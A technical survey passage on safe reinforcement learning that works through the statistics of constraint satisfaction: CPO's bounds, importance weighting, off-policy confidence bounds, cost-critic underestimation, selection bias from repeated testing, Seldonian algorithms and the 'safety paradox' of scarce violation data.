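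The experiments in "Constrained Policy Optimization" (2017) used simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. With the paper's algorithm, CPO, average cost settled almost exactly at the limit in the simpler tasks and approximately at the limit in the rest. An algorithm that learned a penalty weight alongside the policy overshot more often, with a large spike on one four-legged robot. In most tasks the plotted cost included the safety margin. Without the margin, CPO came close to meeting the constraint but did not fully satisfy it. The curves are averages over five or ten runs, which can hide a single run above the limit.

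Later comparisons have been less favourable to CPO. Tangri and Calliess trained CPO and two other baselines on a simulated walking robot with a limited battery and on a grid of snow and ice. They report that the baselines committed violations during training, while their own algorithm committed none in environments where avoiding them was feasible. The comparison is not quite even, because CPO limits the average cost, whereas Tangri and Calliess wanted to limit the probability of a high cost.

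Their algorithm keeps CPO's surrogate and trust region but enforces a stricter condition. For a cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality bounds the chance of reaching a threshold ρ > μ by σ²/(σ² + (ρ−μ)²), whatever the shape of the distribution. To keep that bound under 5% with a threshold of 100 and a mean of 50, σ must be below about 11.5. If costs were normally distributed, σ could be as high as about 30 (our arithmetic). Their bound on the violation after an update contains the same factor √(2δ)γ/(1−γ)² as CPO's, so this extra margin probably explains more of the clean training record than the bound does.

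OpenAI's Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, are the usual test suites for constrained learners. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest violations among the methods it compares on Safety-Gymnasium. Nine years after CPO, it still describes zero violations as a significant challenge.

### Reweighting whole episodes

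The surrogate leaves the state distribution uncorrected. *Importance weighting* corrects it by counting each old episode in proportion to how much more likely it would have been under the new policy. The starting distribution and the transition rule are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, which leaves

w = π′(a₀|s₀)/π(a₀|s₀) × π′(a₁|s₁)/π(a₁|s₁) × …

The learner knows every term, so it needs no model of the environment. Averaging w times the cost over old episodes gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected cost. Replacing the cost with 1 for each satisfying episode and 0 for each violating one gives an estimate of p(θ).

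In the aisle example with both probabilities raised to 0.5, an episode with a collision has a weight of 5 × 5 = 25. Collisions occur in 1% of the old episodes, so the expected weighted average is 0.25. This equals the true cost, whereas the surrogate's estimate was 0.09. But an estimate from a finite sample can be far from the true cost. A sample of 100 old episodes has a 37% chance of containing no collisions, which makes the estimate zero. One collision gives an estimate of 0.25, and two give 0.5.

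*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) measures this loss of precision with the *effective sample size*, which is the number of old episodes, N, divided by the mean squared weight. It is roughly the number of episodes from the new policy that would be equally informative. The mean squared weight in the aisle example is 7.2, so a hundred old episodes are about as informative as 14 from the new policy.

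Long episodes make the estimate much less precise, because the ratios multiply. Suppose that the mean squared ratio is 1.05 at each step and that the steps are independent. Over 50 steps, the mean squared weight is 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5, so 1,000 episodes have an effective sample size of about 87. At 1.2 per step, the mean squared weight is about 9,100 and the effective sample size is about 0.1 (our arithmetic). Neither figure requires a drastic change in policy. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, 1.05 corresponds to a new policy that chooses one of them 61% of the time, and 1.2 to one that chooses it 72% of the time. At 1.2, more than half of the episodes have a weight below 0.004, even though the average weight is 1. A few rare episodes account for nearly all of the estimate, and a sample of 1,000 will probably miss the most important of them.

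The standard diagnostic, the effective sample size, can hide this. It is usually estimated from the observed weights, as 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the total. This estimate can never be less than 1, and it is misleadingly high when the sample happens to contain none of the huge weights. Yang and colleagues use importance weights to correct for violations that they collected on purpose. The products that form these weights became so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so they now limit the KL divergence between their two policies.

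CPO's surrogate applies the ratio only to the current action, not to the earlier actions that led to the current state. This keeps the variance down but biases the estimate. The product of the ratios over the whole episode gives an unbiased estimate, but in long episodes its variance is too high to be useful unless the two policies are very close.

### Actions the old policy never took

Importance weighting needs *overlap*, meaning that every action the new policy π′ might take has some probability under the old policy π. Without overlap, some of the new policy's episodes cannot occur in the old data, so reweighting cannot account for them, however much data there is.

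Suppose the old robot never entered the crowded aisle, and the new one enters it half the time and drives fast on half of those occasions. The true chance of a collision is 0.25. All the old episodes took the clear aisle, and each gets a weight of 0.5/1 = 0.5. What the learner concludes depends on what it chooses to estimate (our arithmetic):

| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 0.25 | 0 |
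| Chance of no collision | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no collision, divided by the average weight | 0.75 | 1 |

The first two estimates are too low because the missing episodes contribute nothing to either. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that this holds for any return that cannot be negative. They were estimating reward, where an underestimate is cautious. Underestimating violations is dangerous, so a learner designed for safety should estimate the chance of satisfying the constraint instead.

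The last row shows the self-normalised estimator, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes. Metelli and colleagues recommend it for its lower variance. Here the weights average 0.5 when they should average 1, a sign that half of the new policy's behaviour is missing from the data. Dividing by that average hides this sign, and the new policy appears perfectly safe.

The surrogate has the same gap. It needs A(s,a) for actions the old policy never tried, and a neural network will extrapolate values for them without any observed outcomes.

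### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

Thomas and colleagues use importance weighting to compute a lower bound on a new policy's expected return from old episodes, without running the new policy. If the chosen error rate is 5%, the bound holds with at least 95% confidence. Their method scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, so it applies directly to the satisfaction probability.

The difficulty comes from rare, huge weights. One test used 100,000 weighted episodes of 20 steps from mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible value, so it gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the expected return, even though that return cannot be negative.

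Their solution is to cap each weighted return at a threshold c. Capping can only lower an average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With n episodes, error rate α, and Ȳ and σ̂² for the average and sample variance of the capped values, the bound is

Ȳ − 7c·ln(2/α)/(3(n−1)) − √(2σ̂²·ln(2/α)/n).

A high cap c increases the second term, and a low one reduces Ȳ. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. On the mountain car episodes, their bound was 0.154, compared with 0.055 from the best existing inequality. That inequality also requires all the episodes to come from one policy, whereas theirs allows many. Theirs still requires the episodes to be independent, and a learner's episodes are not independent if its early results shaped its later policies.

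The guarantee covers one candidate fixed in advance, and it weakens if the same episodes were also used to select that candidate. Capping the weighted costs lowers their average, so it would not give a valid upper limit on cost. This is another reason to work with the satisfaction probability.

The method needs a great deal of data. In a simulator of online advertising built from a large company's records, Thomas and colleagues compared a new policy with a true return of 0.086 to an existing one with a return of 0.0765. Each episode had 20 steps, with two possible actions. They needed 2 million episodes to establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and with 5 million the lower bound on its return had reached only 0.0803. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that many episodes. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that the requirement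 rules the method out where data are scarce, as in robotics.

Estimating a new policy's safety from old data can take far more episodes than running the policy itself. Suppose the new policy satisfies the constraint in 95% of its episodes, the developer wants a lower bound of 0.9, and weights and violations are unrelated. With 50 steps and a mean squared ratio of 1.05, we calculate that the formula requires about 30,000 old episodes, even if we ignore its second term. If the developer runs the new policy instead, every weight equals 1, and the same formula with both terms included requires a little over 400 episodes. Whether needing fewer episodes justifies running the new policy depends on how much damage an untested policy could do in those 400 episodes.

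Stronger assumptions allow tighter bounds. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use normal approximations instead. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh compared three kinds of 95% lower bound on artificial data with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns. Over 100,000 trials, the strict bound was never wrong. Student's t-test was wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% in large ones. A bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate its spread, stayed near 5% throughout. The t-test's low error rate in small samples depends on the direction of the bound, because a sample that misses the long tail has too low an average. This makes a lower bound safe but would make an upper bound on cost too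 optimistic.

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) derives its bounds from the value function instead of importance weights, so its method can use data from unknown or mixed policies. But the bounds rely on the assumption that the value function belongs to a particular class of smooth functions.

### Measuring the shift to limit the update

Predictions get worse as the policy changes, so a learner can measure the change and stop before they become worthless. Metelli and colleagues' algorithm does this through its objective. It maximises a lower bound on the new policy's return, which is the weighted estimate minus a term that grows with the mean squared weight, and it collects new episodes after each round of optimisation. For a satisfaction probability estimated from 1,000 episodes at 95% confidence, that term is 0.14 if the policy has not changed and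 0.47 if the mean squared weight is 11.5 (our arithmetic). Even with an unchanged policy and an estimate of 1, the lower bound would be 0.86, too low to certify a requirement of 0.9. The bound is therefore more useful for choosing an update than for certifying that the updated policy meets the requirement.

A recent example comes from language-model training, where one program generates the text and another computes the updates. Small numerical differences make the two programs behave as slightly different policies. In *EPRO*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) predicted how the text-generating policy would change as the parameters changed. They tested the prediction by scaling up a recorded update and measuring the actual probabilities. The prediction was accurate near the starting parameters and became less accurate farther away.

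The learner cannot measure this error during training, so Wang and colleagues use a substitute they call Policy Shift. At each position in a text, it is the standard deviation of log(π′/π) over all possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), weighted by their probabilities under the old policy. The algorithm shrinks updates where the shift is large. Many algorithms look only at the ratio for the token the model produced, which can miss large changes in the probabilities of other tokens. Suppose the old probabilities of three tokens are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the new ones are 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01. If the sample contains the first token, its ratio is 1, the same as if the policy had not changed, while the Policy Shift is about 0.74 (our arithmetic). Wang and colleagues found that Policy Shift identified the tenth of positions with the worst predictions better than the single ratio did.

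Their algorithm had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared on seven mathematics benchmarks with four models. They did not test it on a safety cost, where a rare action can matter more than a hundred common ones. The learner also computes Policy Shift at positions in text that the old policy generated, so it doesn't cover situations that only the new policy will reach.

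## Choosing a policy by the same estimate that judges it

Fresh episodes from the right policy avoid the problems of old data, but they can still mislead a developer who uses them to choose a policy. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate policies and runs each one for 100 episodes. The required satisfaction probability is 0.85, but every candidate has a true p of 0.80, so none is good enough. Each candidate's score, the share of its episodes without a violation, is an unbiased estimate of 0.80. The developer picks the candidate with the highest score.

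The winning score averages about 0.87 (our arithmetic), because luck typically moves a score up or down by about 0.04 and the developer has picked the luckiest of 20 candidates. Each candidate has an 8% chance of scoring above 0.85, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 81%. If the developer runs the winner for another 100 episodes, the new score averages 0.80, because the luck from the first run does not carry over.

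The same thing happens with estimated costs. Let Ĉᵢ be an unbiased estimate of candidate i's true cost Cᵢ. Then

E[min Ĉᵢ] ≤ min Cᵢ.

The lowest estimate is never higher than the estimate for the candidate with the lowest true cost, so on average it is no higher than that candidate's true cost. If chance sometimes gives another candidate a lower estimate, the lowest estimate is on average below that true cost.

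The bias grows with the number of candidates (our arithmetic, again with a true p of 0.80 and 100 episodes each):

| Candidates | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 |

Longer tests reduce this bias. With 1,000 episodes per policy, the best score among 20 policies averages 0.82. A learner that adjusts thousands of parameters in effect searches over far more than 1,000 policies, but many of them behave alike and have similar errors in their estimates, so the table does not give the bias for such a learner.

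Requiring high confidence instead of a high score also helps, but less so as the number of candidates grows. Under the Beta formula, a confidence of 0.98 that p exceeds 0.85 requires 93 satisfying episodes out of 100. A candidate with a true p of 0.84 has only a 0.6% chance of reaching 93. The chance that at least one of 20 such candidates reaches it is about 12%, and for 1,000 candidates it is over 99%.

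### Cost critics

Many learners score individual actions rather than whole policies. They train a *cost critic*, a neural network Q̂(s,a) that predicts the future cost of taking action a in state s, and shift the policy toward actions with a low predicted cost. They therefore select actions using a noisy estimate in every state.

Suppose that ten actions in some state all have a true future cost of 10, and that the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten predictions averages 6.9 (our arithmetic). If the policy takes the action with the lowest prediction, the critic underestimates that action's cost by 3.1 on average, even though it is unbiased for each action.

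The error then spreads, because a critic usually learns from its own predictions. Its training target for action a in state s is

c + γQ̂(s′,a′),

where c is the immediate cost, s′ the next state and a′ the action that the policy takes there. This is called bootstrapping, and it is unrelated to the resampling method of the same name. If the policy prefers a′ because its predicted cost is too low, the target is too low as well. The critic then learns too low a cost for the action that led to s′, and later for the action before that. If selection lowers the prediction by b in every state, the total error approaches γb/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.1 per state grows to 9.9.

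Rewards have the opposite problem, since a learner that seeks high predicted rewards will overestimate them. A common remedy is to train two reward critics and use the lower prediction. To get the same protection for cost, a designer has to train two cost critics and use the higher prediction.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the bias in SAC-Lag, a version of Soft Actor-Critic with a weighted penalty on cost. SAC-Lag learns from stored episodes, most of which come from earlier policies, so its critic often has to predict costs for actions that are rare in the data. To estimate the true cost at different points in training, Wu and colleagues ran the current policy for 100 test episodes and averaged the discounted cost. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated that average, and the policies did poorly at staying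 within the cost limit. The 100-episode average is noisy too, but those episodes were not used to choose the policy, so the noise does not bias the average up or down.

### Adding a margin for uncertainty

The correction that Wu and colleagues propose is to train several critics on the same data, starting from different random weights, and to replace the single prediction with

average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions.

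The standard deviation stands for uncertainty, on the assumption that the critics' predictions differ most where data are scarce. Suppose six critics predict costs of 20, 22, 23, 25, 26 and 28 against a limit of 25. Their average is 24, which is within the limit. Their standard deviation is about 2.6, so the corrected estimate is 25.3 with k = 0.5 and 29.3 with k = 2, both over the limit.

The correction can reduce reward. A policy with a true cost of 24 may be acceptable, but the learner will reject it if the corrected estimate is 26. Wu and colleagues found that a larger k generally lowered the cost, but too large a k reduced the reward. When k was zero, violations were much more frequent, and on two tasks the learner never settled on a policy within the limit.

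They added a term to the objective that keeps the policy steadier near the limit. A steadier policy keeps visiting the same region, so the critics are trained on more data from that region and their estimates differ less, which shrinks the margin. With k set to 0.5 on nearly every task, the combined method had fewer violations during training than the other off-policy algorithms they tested.

They also tried it on a real advertising platform, where an automated policy bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers, each with a target return on its spending. The platform updated the policy only once a week. In the fourth week, the violation rate for those targets was 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the four other algorithms. Despite this improvement, the policy was still far from reliably meeting the constraint.

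An ensemble can also miss errors that its critics share, because they all learn from the same data. If that data doesn't include a certain hazard, the critics may all predict a low cost for it, and their close agreement makes the margin small where it should be large. A learner that searches for low corrected estimates will tend to find such cases.

### Remembering where violations happened

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) found the same bias in two other algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian. PID Lagrangian adjusts the penalty weight with a type of controller also used in thermostats. Gao, Ding and colleagues compared the critics' predictions with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Both algorithms' critics consistently and significantly underestimated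 cost during training.

Gao and colleagues attribute the underestimation to the minimisation of noisy predictions. That is probably part of the cause, but a network whose predictions start near zero and adjust slowly would also underestimate costs early in training, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. Wu and colleagues found something similar on one task where costs were rare. Early in training, even their corrected estimate was not above the true cost, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning from so few costs.

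Gao and colleagues propose MICE, which raises the predicted cost near places where the agent has already violated the constraint.

1. The algorithm stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited, in a compressed form.
2. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states. Each one contributes 0.001/(l² + 0.001), where l is its distance from the new state, so an identical state contributes 1 and a distant one almost nothing.
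3. The square root of the sum, after rescaling, becomes an extra cost. The algorithm multiplies it by a factor β and adds it to the real cost when it trains the critic.
4. The algorithm compares the critic's predictions with the costs in the current policy's own episodes. It raises β if the predictions were too low and lowers it if they were too high.

Because of the last step, MICE does more than add pessimism. It checks the critic against costs that actually occurred under the current policy.

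Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in running under a speed limit. Each run lasted ten million steps, with six random seeds per method and a cost limit of 25. MICE's estimation error approached zero. On the navigation tasks, it violated the constraint much less than the baselines while earning a similar or higher reward. On the running tasks, Gao and colleagues report zero constraint violations throughout training, based on the plotted average cost rather than single episodes.

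Two comparisons help show what the memory contributes. Using the higher of two critics' predictions reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, and Gao and colleagues attribute the remainder to correlated errors in the two networks. Replacing the memory-based cost with a constant makes every state look more dangerous, which does not help the agent tell which states are dangerous. Constants of 3, 5 and 15 all lowered the reward, and constraint violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3.

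The theory behind MICE is weaker than the experiments. Its bound on the cost after an update is CPO's bound minus the expected total extra cost. The experiments used the same divergence limit and discount factor as the earlier worked example, where CPO's bound was too loose to rule out any policy. The extra cost would have to be very large to bring such a bound down to 25. The proof that the critic converges also requires the extra cost to shrink to zero, so the memory gives less protection as training goes on.

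### Small errors near a fixed limit

Wu and colleagues argue that errors in estimating reward do less harm than errors in estimating cost. If three actions have true values of 50, 40 and 30 and the critic adds 10 to each, the learner still picks the best one because their order hasn't changed. Cost, however, has to stay below a fixed limit. If the limit is 25 and the true cost is 27, underestimating it by 3 makes the policy appear to meet the limit when it doesn't. The learner then lowers the penalty weight when it should raise it.

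Such errors would matter less if learners stayed well away from the limit, but pursuing reward usually moves them toward it. When more risk brings more reward, the best permissible policy has a cost of exactly d, so even a tiny error can change whether a policy is judged permissible.

The limit creates a selection bias even when nobody is trying to minimise the estimated cost. Suppose 20 candidates have true satisfaction probabilities of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and so on down to 0.71, and the riskier ones earn more reward. The developer runs each for 100 episodes, keeps those whose estimated probability is at least 0.85, and chooses the one with the highest reward. Six of the 20 truly meet the requirement, but the developer ends up with one of the other 14 about 85% of the time, and the chosen policy's true probability averages 0.82 (our arithmetic). This happens because choosing by reward favours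 the riskiest of the candidates that passed, which are the ones most likely to have passed by luck.

### Learned cost models for language models

Harm in a chatbot's answer can't be recorded directly, as a collision can in a simulator. Developers can instead ask people to judge a sample of answers and train a model, called a cost model, to predict those judgements. The language model then learns to produce answers that the cost model rates as harmless. Even the recorded cost is therefore a prediction, so collecting new episodes does not remove the cost model's error unless people judge the new answers.

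The simplest form of such optimisation is to generate n answers and keep the one with the lowest predicted harm. In an example we invented, the predicted harm for 99% of answers is the true harm plus the cost model's error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining 1% are of a kind absent from the cost model's training data. Their true harm is 2 points above average, but their predicted harm is 10 points below average.

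| Answers to choose from | Predicted harm of the chosen answer | True harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 10 | −2.9 | −0.8 |
| 100 | −7.6 | +0.6 |
| 1,000 | −10.0 | +2.0 |

Choosing from ten answers reduces harm, but by less than a third of what the model predicts. With a hundred, the chosen answer is on average more harmful than one picked at random, because the hundred usually include a misjudged answer, which is then always chosen. The predicted harm keeps falling as the number of answers grows, so a developer who watched only that number would think the answers were getting safer.

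The cost model is the same in every row, and so is its average accuracy on ordinary answers. But selection pushes the language model toward answers that the cost model gets wrong. Testing the cost model on ordinary answers before optimisation would therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers the language model produces afterward.

### Reusing test data

One safeguard is to set aside some data for testing. In reinforcement learning, this might be a fixed set of simulated scenarios on which the developer runs every new policy. The results are trustworthy for the first policy because the scenarios had no influence on it. But if the developer adjusts the training in response to the score, the scenarios influence the next policy.

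Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) give the example of Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, where entrants see their scores on one test set as they refine their models, and the organisers use a new test set for the final ranking. Comparing the two sets of scores often reveals significant overfitting to the first test set. The amount of data needed to answer m questions grows only with the logarithm of m if all the questions are written down in advance, but it can grow in proportion to m if each question can depend on earlier answers and the answers are simple averages over the same data.

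Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) later demonstrated the effect on pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier can predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both the training set and the test set, which was supposed to expose overfitting.

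Their remedy, Thresholdout, gives the analyst only indirect access to the test set. If the training and test results for a question are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the test data. If they differ, it returns the test result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The analyst can ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

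The guarantee requires a lot of data for a safety test. Suppose a developer wants to check 100 policies to within 0.05, with 95% confidence across all the answers and a Thresholdout budget of 10. The theorem requires about 55 million test examples. A standard bound requires about 1,660 fresh episodes per policy, or 166,000 in total (our arithmetic). Thresholdout would need less data than fresh testing only beyond about 30,000 policies. Dwork and colleagues say that the theoretical settings are not meant to be used directly, and their own experiment used looser ones. Still, a developer who can easily generate new episodes should probably do so.

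A less demanding precaution is to reveal only whether each policy passed. Dwork and colleagues use this in a second method, SparseValidate. The chance of a false result is multiplied by at most the number of different sequences of answers the analyst could have seen. Suppose a developer stops at the first pass and learns nothing from the test except "fail". Before the fourteenth test there is only one possible sequence, thirteen fails, so the fourteenth policy cannot depend on any detail of the test data. The chance of a false pass over 14 rounds is then at most 14 times the chance in one round, even with the same test data throughout. If the developer saw each score to the nearest percentage point instead, there would be about 100¹³ possible sequences, and the limit would be too high to be useful.

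### Retraining until a test passes

Fresh episodes in every round remove the dependence on old test data, but repeated testing still creates a problem. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe policy 5% of the time. The developer trains a policy and tests it on fresh episodes, then retrains and tests again if it fails. If every policy is unsafe, the chance that at least one of the first 14 passes is

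1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51.

After 45 rounds it is 90% (our arithmetic). Each test worked as intended, but the developer defeated the procedure by ignoring the failures and keeping the first success.

The 5% figure applies to policies at the limit. Clearly unsafe policies pass far less often. If the requirement is 0.85, a policy must complete at least 92 of 100 episodes without a violation to pass a test at the 5% level. A policy with a true p of 0.80 has less than a 0.1% chance of doing so in one round, and about a 1% chance of doing so at least once in 14 rounds. But a learner rewarded for taking risks tends to propose policies near the limit.

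Even with a 5% false-pass rate, far more than 5% of the policies that pass can be unsafe. Suppose that one retrained policy in ten is safe and that safe policies pass 80% of the time. Then 8% of all policies are safe and pass, and 4.5% are unsafe and pass, so more than a third of the policies that pass are unsafe (our arithmetic).

The developer can keep the overall error rate to 5% by deciding in advance how many rounds to allow and dividing the 5% among them. If the test allows no violations, 19 clean episodes are enough to conclude at the 5% level that p exceeds 0.85. With the 5% spread over 14 rounds, the test needs 35. The 16 extra episodes add little work, but they make safe policies fail more often. A policy with a true p of 0.95 has a 38% chance of passing the 19-episode test and only a 17% chance of passing the 35-episode test. A longer test that allowed a few violations would pass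 such a policy more often at the same error rate.

### Separating selection data from safety data

Seldonian algorithms build this caution into the learning procedure. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* presented the framework in *Science* in 2019. The user specifies a constraint that rules out an undesirable behaviour, along with a tolerance δ. The algorithm must keep the probability of returning a solution that violates the constraint to at most δ.

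UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, an online tutorial, describes the simplest version.

1. The algorithm splits its data into candidate data and safety data.
2. It uses the candidate data to choose one solution.
3. It uses the safety data to compute an upper bound on that solution's violation.
4. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the solution. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

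The guarantee holds however the algorithm chose the candidate, as long as it did not use the safety data to choose. Thomas and colleagues point out that without the split, an algorithm that tests just two policies on the same data can have an error rate of 2δ.

Selection bias still affects the choice of candidate, but there it wastes effort instead of causing harm. To avoid proposing solutions that will fail, the algorithm uses the candidate data to predict the result of the safety test. When the objective conflicts with the constraint, these predictions tend to be overconfident, probably because the search has overfitted the candidate data. The tutorial doubles the width of the confidence interval at this stage and calls this a hack. Thomas and colleagues found that with few episodes, the search tends to pick a policy that is predicted to pass easily but then fails. They limit the search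 to mixtures of the existing policy and a new one, and choose the proportions by cross-validation.

Nobody seems to know the best way to divide the data. Thomas and colleagues use 20% to choose the candidate. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40%, calls the figure arbitrary and leaves the best division as an open question. Using more data to choose the candidate gives a better candidate but leaves less for the test, so a good candidate is more likely to fail.

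"No Solution Found" is necessary because sometimes no algorithm could establish safety from the available data. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) suggests going back to an existing solution in that case, but does not assume that solution meets the constraint. It also notes that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies the definition, which shows that the guarantee applies to the whole procedure, not to each solution it returns. If δ is 5% and the algorithm returns a solution in 10% of runs, up to half of the returned solutions could be unsafe without violating the guarantee (our arithmetic).

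Repeated use weakens the protection further. If the algorithm finds no solution and the developer studies the safety data to learn why, those data influence the next candidate and can no longer serve as its safety data. The developer can move them to the candidate data and collect new episodes for the next test, but each run then has its own 5% risk. Thomas and colleagues also describe an incremental algorithm that runs their procedure repeatedly to produce a series of improvements. Their guarantee applies to each policy separately, so with δ at 5% it would allow an average of 0.7 unsafe policies in a series of 14.

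*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes the further limitation that a Seldonian algorithm can certify what it returns but cannot regulate a policy that someone else has already trained. A developer with such a policy could still run just the safety test, with data that was not used to train the policy. If the policy failed, the test would not show how to make it safer.

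## Losing the violations that the estimate needs

A learner that becomes safer produces fewer violations, and it needs violations to learn what is dangerous. Write q for the violation rate, 1 − p(θ). If a frozen policy runs for n episodes, the standard error of its observed violation rate is √(q(1−q)/n). For 2,000 episodes, our arithmetic gives:

| True violation rate | Expected violations | Standard error (percentage points) | Relative standard error | Chance of seeing none |
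|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 0.49 | 10% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.22 | 22% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.07 | 71% | 13.5% |

As the policy gets safer, the absolute error falls and the relative error rises. A developer who only wants to know whether p exceeds 0.9 benefits from the smaller absolute error. The relative error matters when comparing two policies that are both fairly safe. If one has a violation rate of 0.1% and the other 0.2%, and each runs for 2,000 episodes, the worse one will show no more violations than the better one about 27% of the time. With rates of 5% and 10%, this practically never happens. Relative error also matters when a policy will run for many episodes. A policy with a rate of 0.1% may well show no violations in its test, but it will still cause about 1,000 violations in a million episodes.

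The learner has a harder task than the developer because it must learn which states and actions lead to violations, and two examples provide very little evidence for that.

### The safety paradox

Yang and colleagues argue that this shortage limits how safe a learner can become. As the policy improves, violating samples become rarer, so the learner's estimate of danger gets worse, and the policy that relies on it becomes less safe. They call this the safety paradox and contrast it with the shortage of rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, where each success produces more of the data that the learner needs.

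Their estimate of danger is the *constraint decay function*,

F(x) = E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps before the policy, starting from state x, first violates the constraint. A state that already violates the constraint has F = 1, and a state from which the policy can never reach a violation has F = 0. With γ = 0.97, the value in their experiments, a certain violation 10 steps ahead gives 0.74 and one 100 steps ahead gives 0.05.

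A neural network learns F by bootstrapping, much as a cost critic does. Its training target is 1 in a violating state, and in every other state it is γ times the network's own prediction for the next state. Violating states therefore supply the only positive targets that are not predictions, and everything the network learns about danger spreads from them back to earlier states.

The policy pursues reward wherever the predicted F is at most 0.1 and tries to lower F everywhere else. Yang and colleagues allow this tolerance because a trained network almost never predicts exactly zero. By our arithmetic, a prediction of 0.1 could mean a violation that is certain to happen 76 steps ahead or a 14% chance of one 10 steps ahead. An error of about 0.1 can also make the policy pursue reward in a state where it should be avoiding danger.

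### Does the theorem prove it?

The theory has two parts. The first bounds the error of an estimate F̂, the average of γᴺ over K independent runs from the same state:

E[|F̂ − F| / F] ≤ |ln γ|·σ/√K + (ln γ)²·σ²/γ^μ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N. The second shows that σ is at least as large for a safer policy, where "safer" means less likely to move closer to a violation at each step. Since μ also grows, a safer policy has a higher bound.

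However, a higher upper bound does not prove a higher error. The bound's second term also does not shrink as K grows, even though an average of independent runs converges to the true value, so the bound must overstate the error for large K.

Yang and colleagues illustrate their result with a random walk, which is simple enough to compare the bound with the actual error. A walker starts L steps from a hazard and at each step moves toward it with probability b or away from it with probability 1 − b. The mean of N is L/(2b−1) and its variance is 4b(1−b)L/(2b−1)³. (They give L² in the variance, which appears to be a slip, but the variance still grows as the walker becomes safer.) We calculated the following for L = 10, γ = 0.97 and K = 100:

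| Chance b of stepping toward the hazard | Mean steps to violation | Bound on relative error | Actual relative standard error | Actual absolute standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 5.2 | 0.06 | 0.019 |
| 0.51 | 500 | about 5 billion | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 0.4 | infinite | none | 0.88 | 0.005 |

The bound is far too loose to show how large the error is. But the relative error rises as the walker becomes safer, so the first step of the paradox holds in this example. The absolute error rises and then falls.

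The theorem does not cover the last row. A walker that usually steps away from the hazard reaches it in only 1.7% of runs, so the average number of steps to a violation is infinite. Yang and colleagues require that average to be finite. Their second result assumes that the policy moves closer to a violation with a probability of at least 0.5 at every step, and it covers only states that are far from a violation but from which the policy can still reach one. A policy that a developer would consider deploying should spend most of its time in states that do not meet these conditions.

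The theorem also is about averages over complete runs, whereas their algorithm learns by bootstrapping. They argue that the greater variance carries over to the bootstrapped targets but do not prove a bound for that case.

A worse estimate does not necessarily make the policy less and less safe. If errors in F lead the policy into danger, the policy will commit new violations, and these will improve the estimate. This should produce long safe periods with occasional bursts of violations, which is roughly what the experiments show.

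### The experiments

Because the theorem leaves so much open, the evidence for the paradox comes mainly from experiments. Yang and colleagues used 14 Safety-Gymnasium environments, with five random seeds for each algorithm. In eight, one of two simple robots had to complete a navigation task, such as reaching a goal while avoiding hazards. In the other six, simulated animals and humanoids had to run without exceeding a speed limit.

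The most useful comparison is between two versions of the algorithm, both built on the method in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), with and without a remedy for the shortage of violations. Without the remedy, violating samples made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly every environment during the last tenth of training. With it, their share was about ten times as high in most environments.

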